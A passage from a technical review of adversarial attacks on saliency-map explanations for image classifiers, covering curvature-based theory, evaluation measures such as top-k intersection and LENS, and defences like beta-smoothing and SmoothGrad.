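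The loss doesn't penalize the size of the change to the picture, and the attack has no perturbation budget ε. Dombrowski and colleagues instead checked afterwards that the altered pictures closely resembled the originals. Unlike the results of Ghorbani and colleagues, theirs therefore don't show how the damage grows with the budget.

They attacked 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs for each of six methods on the image classifier VGG-16. The methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, PatternAttribution and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. For all six, the new maps closely resembled their targets on all three similarity measures. PatternAttribution had passed all the constant-shift tests but did not withstand this attack.

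The network's label stayed the same for every photograph. The median distance between the old and new class probabilities was about 0.001, so in a typical run no class's probability moved by much more than a tenth of a percentage point. This meets the stricter definition of a fragile explanation for hundreds of pictures, whereas the bull mastiff photograph of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola was a single example. Attacks on the gradient method gave comparable results on three other networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121), and an attack on layer-wise relevance propagation also worked on CIFAR-10.

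Ghorbani and colleagues had already shown a simpler targeted attack, which moved the focus of the map for a trailer truck to a cloud above it. The attack required choosing a target region by hand for each photograph, so they reported no averages. Taking the target from another photograph removes that manual step but is much harder for the attacker, who has to reproduce a whole pattern of scores.

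An attacker can adjust all 150,528 values in a VGG-16 input but has to match only 50,176 pixel scores and 1,000 outputs. This makes it plausible that some picture matches them all, but it doesn't explain why one exists so close to the original.

### How fast the gradient turns

For the plain gradient method, the question is how much the gradient of the class score S changes when the input moves from x to x + δ. Ghorbani and colleagues used the standard first-order approximation:

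∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H · δ

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of S with respect to the inputs. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which pixel i's score in the gradient map changes as pixel j gets brighter. The H in the formula for influence functions contained derivatives with respect to the network's weights instead. For a linear model, every entry is zero and the gradient map is the same for all inputs, so an attack can change the map only if the model is non-linear.

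The smallest model with a non-zero Hessian is a single unit, S = g(w·x), where g is a smooth curve such as the softplus. Differentiating once gives the map, and differentiating again gives the Hessian:

∇S = g′(w·x) · w

H = g″(w·x) · w wᵀ

Multiplying H by δ gives g″(w·x) · (w·δ) · w. Dividing each entry by the corresponding entry of the map gives the relative change in the score of input i:

relative change = (w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

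An attacker who may move each input by at most ε maximizes w·δ by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Then w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm of w). Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic for attacks on the label, and here it applies to the map.

The ℓ1 norm tends to grow with the number of inputs, even if training keeps the ordinary length of w fixed. With d equal weights and a length of 1, each weight is 1/√d and their sum is √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture. On this account, the same ε could change the scores of the larger picture about seven times as much. The effect disappears if one input carries nearly all the weight, since the sum then stays near 1 regardless of the number of other inputs.

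It also depends on how one limits the attacker. A limit on each pixel's change lets the total length of the change grow with √d as well. If the total length is capped instead, w·δ cannot exceed that cap times the length of w, and adding pixels makes no difference.

### Why one unit is not enough

The right-hand side of the formula for the relative change does not depend on i, so every score changes by the same factor. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8), g is the softplus with β = 1, and w·x starts at 0, the map is (0.30, 0.40). Raising both inputs by 0.1 increases w·x to 0.14 and changes the map to about (0.32, 0.43). Both scores grow by 7%, so the inputs' shares of the total stay at 43% and 57%.

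Ghorbani and colleagues rescaled their maps so that the scores summed to one, and this attack has no effect on a rescaled map. The single-unit example therefore shows how a change in the map's overall size can grow with dimension, but not the fragility they measured. It also fails another condition, because the same direction changes both the map and the score fastest.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) use the same model in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* to show that the gradient map changes by at most the product of the largest value of |g″|, the squared length of w, and the distance the input moved. This limit is correct, but it concerns only the map's size and not which inputs look important, because every gradient map in this model is a multiple of w.

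For the map to change direction, the model needs at least two units with different weights:

∇S = v₁ · g′(w₁·x) · w₁ + v₂ · g′(w₂·x) · w₂

The map is now a mixture of w₁ and w₂. Changing the input can raise the slope g′ of one unit and lower that of the other, which changes the mixture and therefore the relative importance of the inputs. An image classifier's map mixes many such patterns.

With several units, an attacker can also change the map without changing the score much. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues analyzed a two-layer network whose units have mutually perpendicular weight vectors. The map changes fastest when the input moves along the weight vector of the unit with the largest value of |v · g″(w·x)| ‖w‖². The score changes fastest along the gradient, which combines the weight vectors of all the units. If 100 units contributed equally to the gradient, the angle between these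 two directions would be 84°.

They also measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using a softplus version of their network, and found that the two directions were often nearly perpendicular. This shows that these networks don't behave like the single unit, where the two directions coincide, and that an attacker can disturb the map while barely changing the score. It isn't evidence of a special relationship between map and score, because two directions picked at random in a space with 3,072 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

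### The larger of two inputs

The tiny network that outputs the larger of its two inputs, f = max(x₁, x₂), also shows the mechanism. Its gradient changes from (1, 0) at the point (1.01, 1.00) to (0, 1) at (1.00, 1.01), although the output is 1.01 at both points.

The points (x₁, x₂) with output 1.01 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1.01, 1.01). The gradient is perpendicular to the line the input lies on, so it turns 90° as soon as the input passes the corner. Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that the same can happen in any ReLU network when a small step crosses from one linear piece to the next.

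The example also shows a gap in the first-order account. The Hessian of f is zero at both points, so H · δ predicts no change in the map. The gradient changes only at the corner between them, where the second derivative doesn't exist. For a ReLU network, the approximation makes sense only after the corners are smoothed.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) does no better. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1.01, 1.00) stays on the side where x₁ is larger, so the method averages identical gradients and gives scores of (1.01, 0). For (1.00, 1.01) it gives (0, 1.01). Both results satisfy completeness.

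With a baseline of (0, 0.5), the flip disappears. Most of the line to (1.01, 1.00) now lies where x₂ is larger, so the scores are about (0.02, 0.49). For (1.00, 1.01) they are (0, 0.51). Averaging along a path helps if the path crosses the corner, because moving the endpoint then shifts the crossing only slightly, but not if the whole path runs alongside the corner.

Smoothing the ReLU's corner has a more reliable effect. With a softplus with β = 1 in its place, the gradient is (0.5025, 0.4975) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0.4975, 0.5025) at (1.00, 1.01), so each score changes by only about 0.005 between the two points.

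The order of the two inputs still reverses, however. The top-1 intersection is 0%, and the rank and Pearson correlations are both −1, as they were for the sharp corner. The improvement shows up only in a measure based on the distance between the maps. Smoothing also changes the network's output at both points, from 1.01 to about 1.70.

### The curvature theorem

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a theorem that extends this picture to networks with any number of input variables. With two variables, all the inputs that give the winning class the same score as some input p form a curve, like the right angle above. With three they form a surface, and with d they form an object of d − 1 dimensions, still called a surface. The gradient is perpendicular to it everywhere. An attacker who keeps the score constant has to stay on this surface, so the gradient can change direction only where the surface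 bends.

Principal curvatures measure how a surface bends. An arrow that sticks straight out of a drinks can keeps its direction as it slides from bottom to top, but turns as it slides around the can. The can has a principal curvature of 0 along its length and 1/r around it, where r is its radius. A surface of d − 1 dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of d − 1 mutually perpendicular directions. The one with the largest absolute value, λ_max, limits how much the arrow can turn per unit of distance.

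Distance here means geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route that stays on the surface. In the larger-input example, the two points are 0.014 apart in a straight line, but the route around the corner is 0.020 long.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The network uses softplus units with parameter β.
- Within some small distance of p, the inputs with the same score form one connected piece.
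- Throughout that piece, the gradient's length is at least some positive number c.

Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its own length, so that only its direction remains. Then for every input q in the piece,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ_max · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

where λ_max is the largest curvature anywhere in the piece, d is the geodesic distance and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights and on c.

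The proof first bounds the Hessian. The slope of a softplus unit changes at a rate of at most β/4, and applying this limit through the layers shows that the size of the Hessian is at most β times a constant calculated from the weights. The curvature of the surface equals the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. This step needs the assumption about c because a small change can turn a very short gradient through a large angle. Together, these steps give λ_max ≤ β · C. The total turn along a route is at most the greatest rate of turning times the route's length, so the shortest route gives the tightest limit.

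In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues had sketched a limit based on the weights, which they called suggestive rather than conclusive. It assumes that the product of two functions can change no faster than the product of their maximum rates of change. This is false, because the function x has a rate of change of 1, but x times x becomes steeper without limit. The proof by Dombrowski and colleagues avoids this mistake by adding up a term for each layer.

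For the smoothed version of the two-input example, λ_max works out at 0.71 · β, which makes it possible to compare the theorem with what actually happens between (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01):

| β | Gradient at (1.01, 1.00) | Gradient at (1.00, 1.01) | Actual change in n | Limit λ_max · d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 | about 1.0 |
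| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | more than 10 |
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | none |

### What an upper bound proves

At β = 1, the limit guarantees that no attack confined to the surface can turn the gradient by more than 0.01 over this distance. A limit of 2 or more rules nothing out, because two arrows of length one can never differ by more than 2. A network with a limit of 10 might therefore have stable maps or fragile ones. The limits for deep networks are likely to be too large to rule anything out, because C comes from products of weight sizes over many layers.

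Dividing the inequality by the distance gives λ_max ≥ ‖n(p) − n(q)‖ / d(p, q), so if the gradient turns a lot over a short route, the surface must bend sharply somewhere along it. The phrase "geometry is to blame" in the 2019 paper's title refers to this curvature. For the gradient method, fragility at constant output requires either high curvature or a long route between two similar pictures. But high curvature doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because the surface may bend only in directions that the attacker can't use within the budget. The evidence that an attacker can reach a map of their own choosing comes only from the experiments, since the theorem doesn't imply it.

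Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) found a simpler version in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds H*, the gradient changes by at most H* times the length of any path between the two inputs. The path can be a straight line, so this version doesn't need geodesic distance. It also allows the output to vary a little, as it does in real attacks. They extended the result to ReLU networks by treating each corner as an infinitely narrow spike of curvature with a finite total. In the two-input example, that total is the 90° turn, which stays the same however sharp the corner becomes.

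A drawback of this version is that it limits the change in the gradient itself rather than in its direction. Doubling all of a model's scores doubles its Hessian without making the model any more curved. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient. For a small change to the input, multiplying this normalised curvature by the length of the change gives approximately the largest possible change in the gradient, as a fraction of the gradient's length.

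Srinivas and colleagues also tested whether curvature predicts stability. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an average normalised curvature of 271. Versions trained to be less curved averaged 70, or 25 with an added penalty on large gradients. All three were about 77% accurate. When random noise was added, the change in the gradient closely followed the formula's predicted trend, and the low-curvature models were up to ten times as stable. This is better evidence for the curvature account than the theorem alone, because they lowered the curvature deliberately and kept accuracy about the same. However, they tested stability against noise, not against an attack on the map.

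Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured principal curvature more directly on a related surface, the boundary where two class scores are equal. Near 50 CIFAR-10 test pictures, this boundary was much more curved in the directions that an attack on the label would use than in random directions. If surfaces of constant score have the same property, it would help explain why attacks on maps do so much more damage than noise. They also found that how a network was trained affected curvature far more than its architecture did, so high curvature is not an unavoidable property of deep networks.

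The theorem covers only the plain gradient, although the attack worked on all six methods. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range. The average Pearson correlation between the maps before and after was 0.32 for the gradient, 0.44 for gradient × input, 0.53 for integrated gradients, 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.91 for layer-wise relevance propagation. Noise barely changes the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, yet an attacker can make them show a cat. The 2019 paper left a theory for such methods to future work. Its main evidence for extending the curvature explanation to them is that β-smoothing, a defence that calculates the map with a small β, counteracted the attack for all six methods.

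### Which parts depend on pixels

The central inequality applies beyond images. An appendix to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) derives it for any function with a bounded Hessian, showing that within a radius r, the gradient changes by at most r times the bound. The inputs in the two-input example could also be two blood test results, in a model that bases a risk score on the worse one. If the results are almost equal, a tiny measurement error can change which one is shown as the cause.

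The argument from dimension carries over less well. It requires many inputs, with the weight spread among them, and an attacker who can change them all at once. A sound recording with tens of thousands of samples meets these conditions. For a table with ten columns, the factor √d is only about 3, compared with 388 for an ImageNet picture. With few inputs, the attacker also has less freedom to choose the resulting map. If a model has two inputs and its output must stay fixed, the attacker can move only along a single curve and can produce only the maps that occur on it.

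Attacks can also exploit the fact that real data occupy only a thin slice of the possible inputs. Anders and colleagues made this argument about attacks that change the model, but a small change to a picture can also push it off the slice, into a region where training has done little to constrain the gradient. The argument applies wherever inputs are redundant, as income and taxes were in their loan example, but not to a few independent measurements.

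Text breaks a different assumption, that an input can change by a tiny amount, as when a pixel becomes 1% brighter. A language model does convert each token to a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to those numbers obeys the same inequality. But replacing a word swaps its list for another word's, which is a large change. H · δ is a good approximation only for small changes, so it may be a poor one here, and because r is large, the inequality allows a large change in the map. The curvature account therefore allows for fragile explanations of text but doesn't predict how common they are. It also can't determine whether substituting a word is a small change to the meaning, which depends on how a reader understands the sentence.

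Attention weights need a separate theory because they are not gradients of the score. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that input curvature does not govern the stability of maps made from these weights. A softmax makes the weights sum to one, and in their analysis the limit on an attack is how concentrated the weights can become. They measure this by entropy, which is high when the weights are spread evenly and low when one token has nearly all of them. If a layer can put almost all its attention on one token, an attacker may be able to shift it to another. Keeping the weights nearly even prevents the map from changing much, but the map then can't show any part of the input as important. In experiments on image transformers, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training methods that steadied gradient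 maps often failed to steady attention maps.

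## Whether the map, the model or the measure is at fault, 2018 to 2026

The curvature account explains how a gradient map can change while the output stays constant, but not whether the map is wrong. Three views each fit part of the evidence. The map may correctly describe a model whose gradient changes sharply between nearby inputs. The explanation method may be too unstable, in which case stabilizing it may make the map less accurate. Or the maps may change less than the published figures suggest, because measures such as top-k intersection exaggerate the change.

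### Correct maps of a jagged model

Both maps correctly give the class score's sensitivity, the original at the input x and the new one at x + δ. Ghorbani and colleagues argued that if two correct maps differ greatly, the network is at fault because its sensitivity varies so much over a short distance.

A network that outputs the larger of its two inputs fits this description. A slight rise in x₂ changes the output at (1.00, 1.01) but not at (1.01, 1.00), so a method that gives both points the same gradient map is wrong about x₂ for at least one of them.

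But the explanation method is also partly to blame, since some methods are much less stable than others on the same network. In the CIFAR-10 noise experiment by Dombrowski and colleagues, the average correlation between the maps before and after adding noise ranged from 0.32 to 0.91, depending on the method. The model matters too, since Srinivas and colleagues made gradient maps up to ten times as stable by training less curved networks. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also attributes robustness partly to the model's curvature, but notes that a method can produce explanations that change faster than the model does. LIME is a clear example because it relies on random sampling.

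### When similar inputs should have similar explanations

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg described the "prediction assumption", that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Faithful explanations of those decisions, meaning ones that accurately reflect what the model computes, should then also be similar. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) lists similar explanations for similar inputs among the criteria for a faithful method.

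But a model can violate the assumption. The network that returns the larger of its two inputs outputs 1.01 at both (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), but takes that value from the first input in one case and the second in the other. So even if an attack leaves every output unchanged, the network's reasons may have changed.

The demand is more reasonable when people use the map to learn about the world. In the pathology example, the tumour is in the same place in both images, so if the two maps highlight different regions, at least one of them points to the wrong place. Both maps may still describe the network correctly, but then the network's sensitivity is a poor guide to the tumour's location.

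For some purposes, an explanation must be able to change abruptly when the input changes slightly. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may want to know what to change to get approved, which researchers call recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and change continuously with the input.

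For example, a lender might approve loans of up to €10,000 or at least €20,000, but nothing in between, and let applicants change their request by at most €6,000. Someone who asks for €12,000 can only get a loan by asking for less, so the loan amount should get a negative score. Someone who asks for €18,000 can only get one by asking for more, so the loan amount should get a positive score. If the score rises gradually from negative to positive, it must be zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point gets no advice, even though a change of €6,000 or less would secure the loan.

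### Directions that training leaves free

Anders and colleagues offer a reason why a map can describe a network correctly and still mislead. Real pictures occupy only a thin slice of the possible inputs, and training shapes the gradient only along that slice. Training doesn't constrain the part of the gradient that points away from the slice, because the training data contains no inputs there. They suggest that this part is essentially random, which would help explain why gradient maps look grainy.

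Their theorem about manipulated models quantifies this freedom. If the slice has d dimensions, the input space has D, and all scores are rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, someone who controls the model can match any target map with a mean squared error of at most d/D. This is because the free components match the target exactly, and each of the d constrained components adds at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, which is then divided by D. If CIFAR-10 pictures, with 3,072 values each, lay on a 30-dimensional slice, the error would be at most 0.01.

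Removing the free part of the gradient undoes the disguise in their loan example. The data lie on a plane perpendicular to the direction (0, 0.4, −1), where the inputs are gender, income and taxes, in that order. Subtracting the component in that direction turns both the original weights, (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the disguised ones, (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), into (0.90, 0.09, 0.03). Gender then accounts for 88% of either map.

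Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers whose explanation maps showed the number 42. The maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. After they removed the components pointing away from the slice, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike, so most of the manipulation had used those directions. The correction takes a lot of computation because it requires an estimate of the slice around each picture, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10.

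Because these experiments altered the model, they don't show that attacks on the input exploit the same directions. A direct test would be to attack the corrected maps with altered pictures.

Retraining provides some indirect evidence for the argument of Anders and colleagues. If training leaves part of the gradient to chance, two networks trained for the same task should have different gradient maps. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained networks on two non-overlapping parts of ImageNet and found that their maps for the same photograph could differ considerably. But the maps may also differ because the networks learned to rely on different features of real pictures.

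### What a steadier map can lose

A method that gave every picture the same map would be immune to attack but would reveal nothing about any prediction. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* that such an explanation is optimal if stability is the only goal.

SmoothGrad steadies a saliency map by adding random noise to many copies of a picture, computing a gradient map for each copy and averaging the maps. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) proved that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without smoothing. Other models can be combined with a smoothing function, as in SmoothGrad, which makes their explanations more robust but can also make them less faithful to the original model. Experiments with six explanation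 methods and four network designs supported their theory.

Ye and Farnia derived limits that depend on σ, the standard deviation of the noise that SmoothGrad adds. For a picture with m input values, the distance between the SmoothGrad map and the plain gradient map is at most proportional to σ√m. Their limit on how much the map depends on individual training examples falls as σ rises. They suggest using a map close to the gradient to find the cause of a misclassification, but a map that would change little after retraining to learn about a disease from a network. They define stability in terms of changes to the training data and note that it does not imply robustness to attacks.

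Ye and Farnia treat the plain gradient map as the truth, so by their definition any smoothing makes a map less faithful. The picture changes if a faithful map is one that predicts how the output responds to changes in the input. At the point (1.01, 1.00), the gradient of the larger-input network is (1, 0), and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives about (0.53, 0.47). Multiplying the score of x₁ by a change in x₁ gives the predictions in this table:

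| Change in x₁ | Actual change in output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.003 |
| −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.003 |
| +0.3 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.16 |
| −0.3 | −0.01 | −0.30 | −0.16 |

The gradient is exact for the tiny changes, but SmoothGrad has half the gradient's mean squared error for the two large ones. Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness therefore depends on the size of the changes the map is supposed to explain.

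A theorem in the appendix to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* gives a related result about the worst prediction error of this kind among all inputs near x. If the explanation changes much more than the model does near x, the difference sets a minimum for that error. Removing the excess instability can then make the explanation both more stable and more faithful.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, replaced random sets of pixels with a baseline and checked whether the drop in the class score tracked the total importance of those pixels. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but the least faithful, while integrated gradients and gradient × input were less robust and more faithful. The test may partly explain this result, because it measures how much pixels contribute to the score, which integrated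 gradients and gradient × input estimate, while SmoothGrad estimates the score's sensitivity to them.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested MeTFA, a method for stabilising explanations. It slightly reduced the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual measures, but raised faithfulness considerably on new measures that the same researchers had designed to be robust. They suggest that unstable explanations do well on the usual measures by fitting artefacts. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It attributes the graininess of gradient maps to fine detail that ReLU networks really use, which SmoothGrad removes by in effect explaining a smoother substitute for the network.

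*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argued that robustness should help researchers find faithful explanations, because robust and faithful explanations of the same behaviour should share themes. The constant map shows that robustness alone isn't enough. Agreement between stable maps is informative only if a model that worked differently would have produced different maps.

### Counting a one-pixel shift as a miss

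Top-k intersection gives no credit to a pixel that drops out of the top k, even if the pixel next to it takes its place. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argued that this makes maps look more fragile than they are. Their alternative, LENS, accepts a match within w pixels in any direction. One version gives the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and the other gives the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. For one photograph of a flower, the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues had these effects on the top 1,000 pixels of the integrated-gradients map:

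| Share of pixels | Exact match | Within 1 pixel | Within 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original top pixels near a new one | 14% | 37% | 62% |
| New top pixels near an original one | 14% | 25% | 40% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small clothing pictures, exact matches averaged about 40% after the same attack. Allowing a shift of one pixel raised the average to over 90%. Kamath and colleagues concluded that the attack mostly moves importance to neighbouring pixels.

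They also proved that widening the window never lowers the similarity score between two maps, so a higher score has to be compared with the score expected by chance before it can count as evidence of stability. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and the top 100 were compared using a 3 × 3 window. If both sets of 100 were scattered at random, about 71% of the original map's top pixels would have one of the attacked map's top pixels in their window, compared with 13% for exact matches. The attacked maps beat chance on both measures, but their windowed score of 90% is less impressive next to 71%. Top pixels in real maps tend to cluster, which makes their windows overlap and lowers the chance level.

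The same calculation matters for ImageNet, where Kamath and colleagues allowed shifts of up to three pixels. Under random noise, this raised the overlap between integrated-gradients maps on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 26% to 71%, but 1,000 randomly scattered pixels would score about 63%. The overlap for layer-wise relevance propagation rose only from 10% to 25%, so many of the method's top pixels had moved more than three pixels. Yet this method had the most stable maps in the noise experiment by Dombrowski and colleagues, who used Pearson correlation on CIFAR-10. The two experiments also used different networks and noise, but the contrast is a reason not to rank methods by a single measure.

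Kamath and colleagues also proposed spreading out the top pixels by skipping any that lie too close to one already chosen. For the flower photograph, this raised the two-pixel scores to 93% and 95%. With a three-pixel tolerance on ImageNet, all six methods they tested on an ordinary network scored between 75% and 87% under random noise. However, 1,000 windows of 7 × 7 pixels could cover up to 98% of a 50,176-pixel picture, so even unrelated maps could score highly.

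To test which measure fits human judgment, they showed people pairs of maps from the flower dataset, one for the original picture and one for a noisy or attacked version. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k intersection. But they counted an answer as agreeing with LENS if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both relatable to the picture, or preferred the altered map. Someone who noticed the change could therefore be counted as agreeing with LENS, even though LENS gives that change less weight.

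The attacks were also aimed at the older measures. When Kamath and colleagues aimed the top-k attack at LENS instead, it became weaker by both measures, and they concluded that a strong attack on LENS may require different ideas. Their scores may therefore understate the worst case. Allowing for shifts of a few pixels also cannot explain the targeted attacks, which give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. The criticism applies mainly to random noise and to attacks that reshuffle pixels within an object.

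Researchers do not agree on a replacement measure either. In the 2024 conference paper *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues object that measures based on the distance between maps diverge from human perception. They propose measuring the stability of the top-k features instead.

### Taking the model's own change into account

In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues proposed measures that compare the change in an explanation with a change in the model. One of them, relative output stability, is

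max ‖(e(x′) − e(x)) / e(x)‖ / ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

where e is the explanation, h is the list of class scores, and the maximum runs over nearby inputs x′ with the same label. Lower values mean more stability, and a small constant keeps the denominator above zero. Another version divides by the relative change in the network's internal activity.

For the larger-input network, the choice of denominator matters a great deal. The network's output is the same at (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), so relative output stability scores the new map as a severe failure. But the network's one ReLU goes from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%, so the internal version of the measure penalizes the new map less. The internal version also comes closer to testing the prediction assumption, because it measures whether the computation changed.

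A small denominator can also distort comparisons between models. Bhusal and colleagues found that training CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial images made their gradient maps more stable under input noise but worsened relative output stability from 2.33 to 2.55. On Fashion-MNIST, it worsened from 11.03 to 13.12. One possible reason is that such training also makes the class scores change less, which shrinks the denominator. A model could then get a worse result even though its maps had changed less.

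Kiourti and colleagues proposed a different solution in December 2025. They call two inputs similar only if they are close together and the model gives the predicted class nearly the same score for both. Their measure is the average distance between an input's map and the maps of inputs similar to it. To find these similar inputs, they train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce pictures that the other misclassifies as real. They train a new pair for every picture, using about 1,500 copies of the picture as the real examples. Training takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture.

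Kiourti and colleagues tested their measure of explanation methods on well-trained and deliberately undertrained networks, such as a CIFAR-10 network with 83.9% accuracy and another with 56.9%. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both. An older measure based on nearby training pictures ranked integrated gradients last on the better network and fourth on the worse one. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that their measure separates the quality of the explanation method from that of the model.

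But a consistent ranking could have a simpler cause. The measure uses plain distances, so a method that produces larger scores will tend to look less robust on any network. The experiments also used a loose limit of 5 units on the class score. If the predicted class starts with a probability of 99.9% and its score falls by 5 while the others stay the same, its probability drops to 87%. Dombrowski and colleagues had already kept outputs much closer than that in 2019. An average over generated pictures can also miss a rare, damaging change.

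### What a fair test has to control for

To tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault, a test should run several methods on the same network and the same method on several networks. It should rescale all maps to a common total. It should also fix the settings that define each explanation, including the baseline, because Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions have meaning only relative to such assumptions.

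The alteration should leave every class probability nearly unchanged, not just the label. Where researchers can inspect the network, they should also measure how much its internal activity changed. A large change would suggest that the new map reflects a new computation. Checking whether the altered picture still lies close to real data would help show whether the attack relies on directions that training does not constrain.

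Every similarity score needs to be compared with the scores for random noise of the same size and for unrelated maps with similar clustering. A test can show the worst case only if the attack targets the measure that the researchers report.

The test should include a constant map, which is the same for every input. Such a map is perfectly stable, so the test also needs a separate measure of faithfulness that the constant map fails. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a related check in 2018, which randomises some of the network's weights to see whether the map changes. The measure of faithfulness should use input changes of the size that the map's users care about, because a map that is accurate for tiny changes may be wrong for large ones.

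## Attempts to make explanations stable, 2019 to 2026

Some methods smooth the explanation without changing the network. Others train networks whose saliency maps change less, and a third group computes explanations with a proven limit on how much they can change. Evaluating each method means checking how much it reduces accuracy or faithfulness, how much computation it adds, and whether it still works against an attacker who knows about it.

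### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues published a repair, β-smoothing, together with their attack in 2019. It needs no retraining and leaves predictions unchanged, because the original ReLU network still makes them. A copy with the same weights but softplus units produces the saliency map. The limit in their curvature theorem is proportional to the softplus parameter β, so they chose a small value, around 1.

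SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, turns out to be closely related. For a network with a single unit, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same map. The gradient of ReLU(w·x) is w when w·x is positive and zero otherwise. Its average over noisy copies is therefore w times the share of copies in which w·x is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve close to the normal one, that share is exactly the slope of a softplus:

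average of ∇ReLU(w·(x − noise)) = ∇softplus(w·x), with β/‖w‖ as the softplus parameter

The noise here has a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. If w has length 1, β is 1 and w·x is 0.5, then the unit stays on for 62% of the noisy copies, and both methods return 0.62·w.

The parameter depends on ‖w‖ because the same noise disturbs a unit more when its weights are large. One β for a whole deep network therefore can't match one level of noise at the input. The proof covers only a single layer, and for deeper networks Dombrowski and colleagues observed only that the two kinds of map look alike. In practice, β-smoothing is faster because it takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs a pass for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

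Both smoothing methods undid the original attack. As Dombrowski and colleagues lowered β, the map of an altered photograph moved away from the attacker's target and back towards the original map, for all six explanation methods. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. But the attacker in this test had designed the attack against the unsmoothed map, without knowing about the defence.

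They then ran 100 targeted attacks directly on smoothed versions of the gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation. The new maps resembled their targets less than in the original attack, even though the photographs had changed by as much or more. The two kinds of smoothing did about equally well. Most of the attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, usually with a smaller step size, whereas most of the original attacks had run for 1,500. Fewer steps may be enough if smooth maps are easier to search, but longer attacks might also have done better. The experiments did not cover the easier task of spoiling a map without choosing what replaces it.

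The drawback of β-smoothing is that the map describes a softened network instead of the one that made the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that gradient maps computed with a small β start to resemble those from layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. A smoothed gradient map may therefore be closer to the output of a different explanation method.

### Penalising unstable maps during training

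Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, changed the network instead. They trained it to minimise

loss(x) + λ · max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

where the maximum runs over all pictures x′ within the budget of x. IG(x, x′) is integrated gradients applied to the training error, with the original picture as the baseline and the altered one as the input. Each entry is one pixel's contribution to the change in error, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of these contributions, ignoring their signs.

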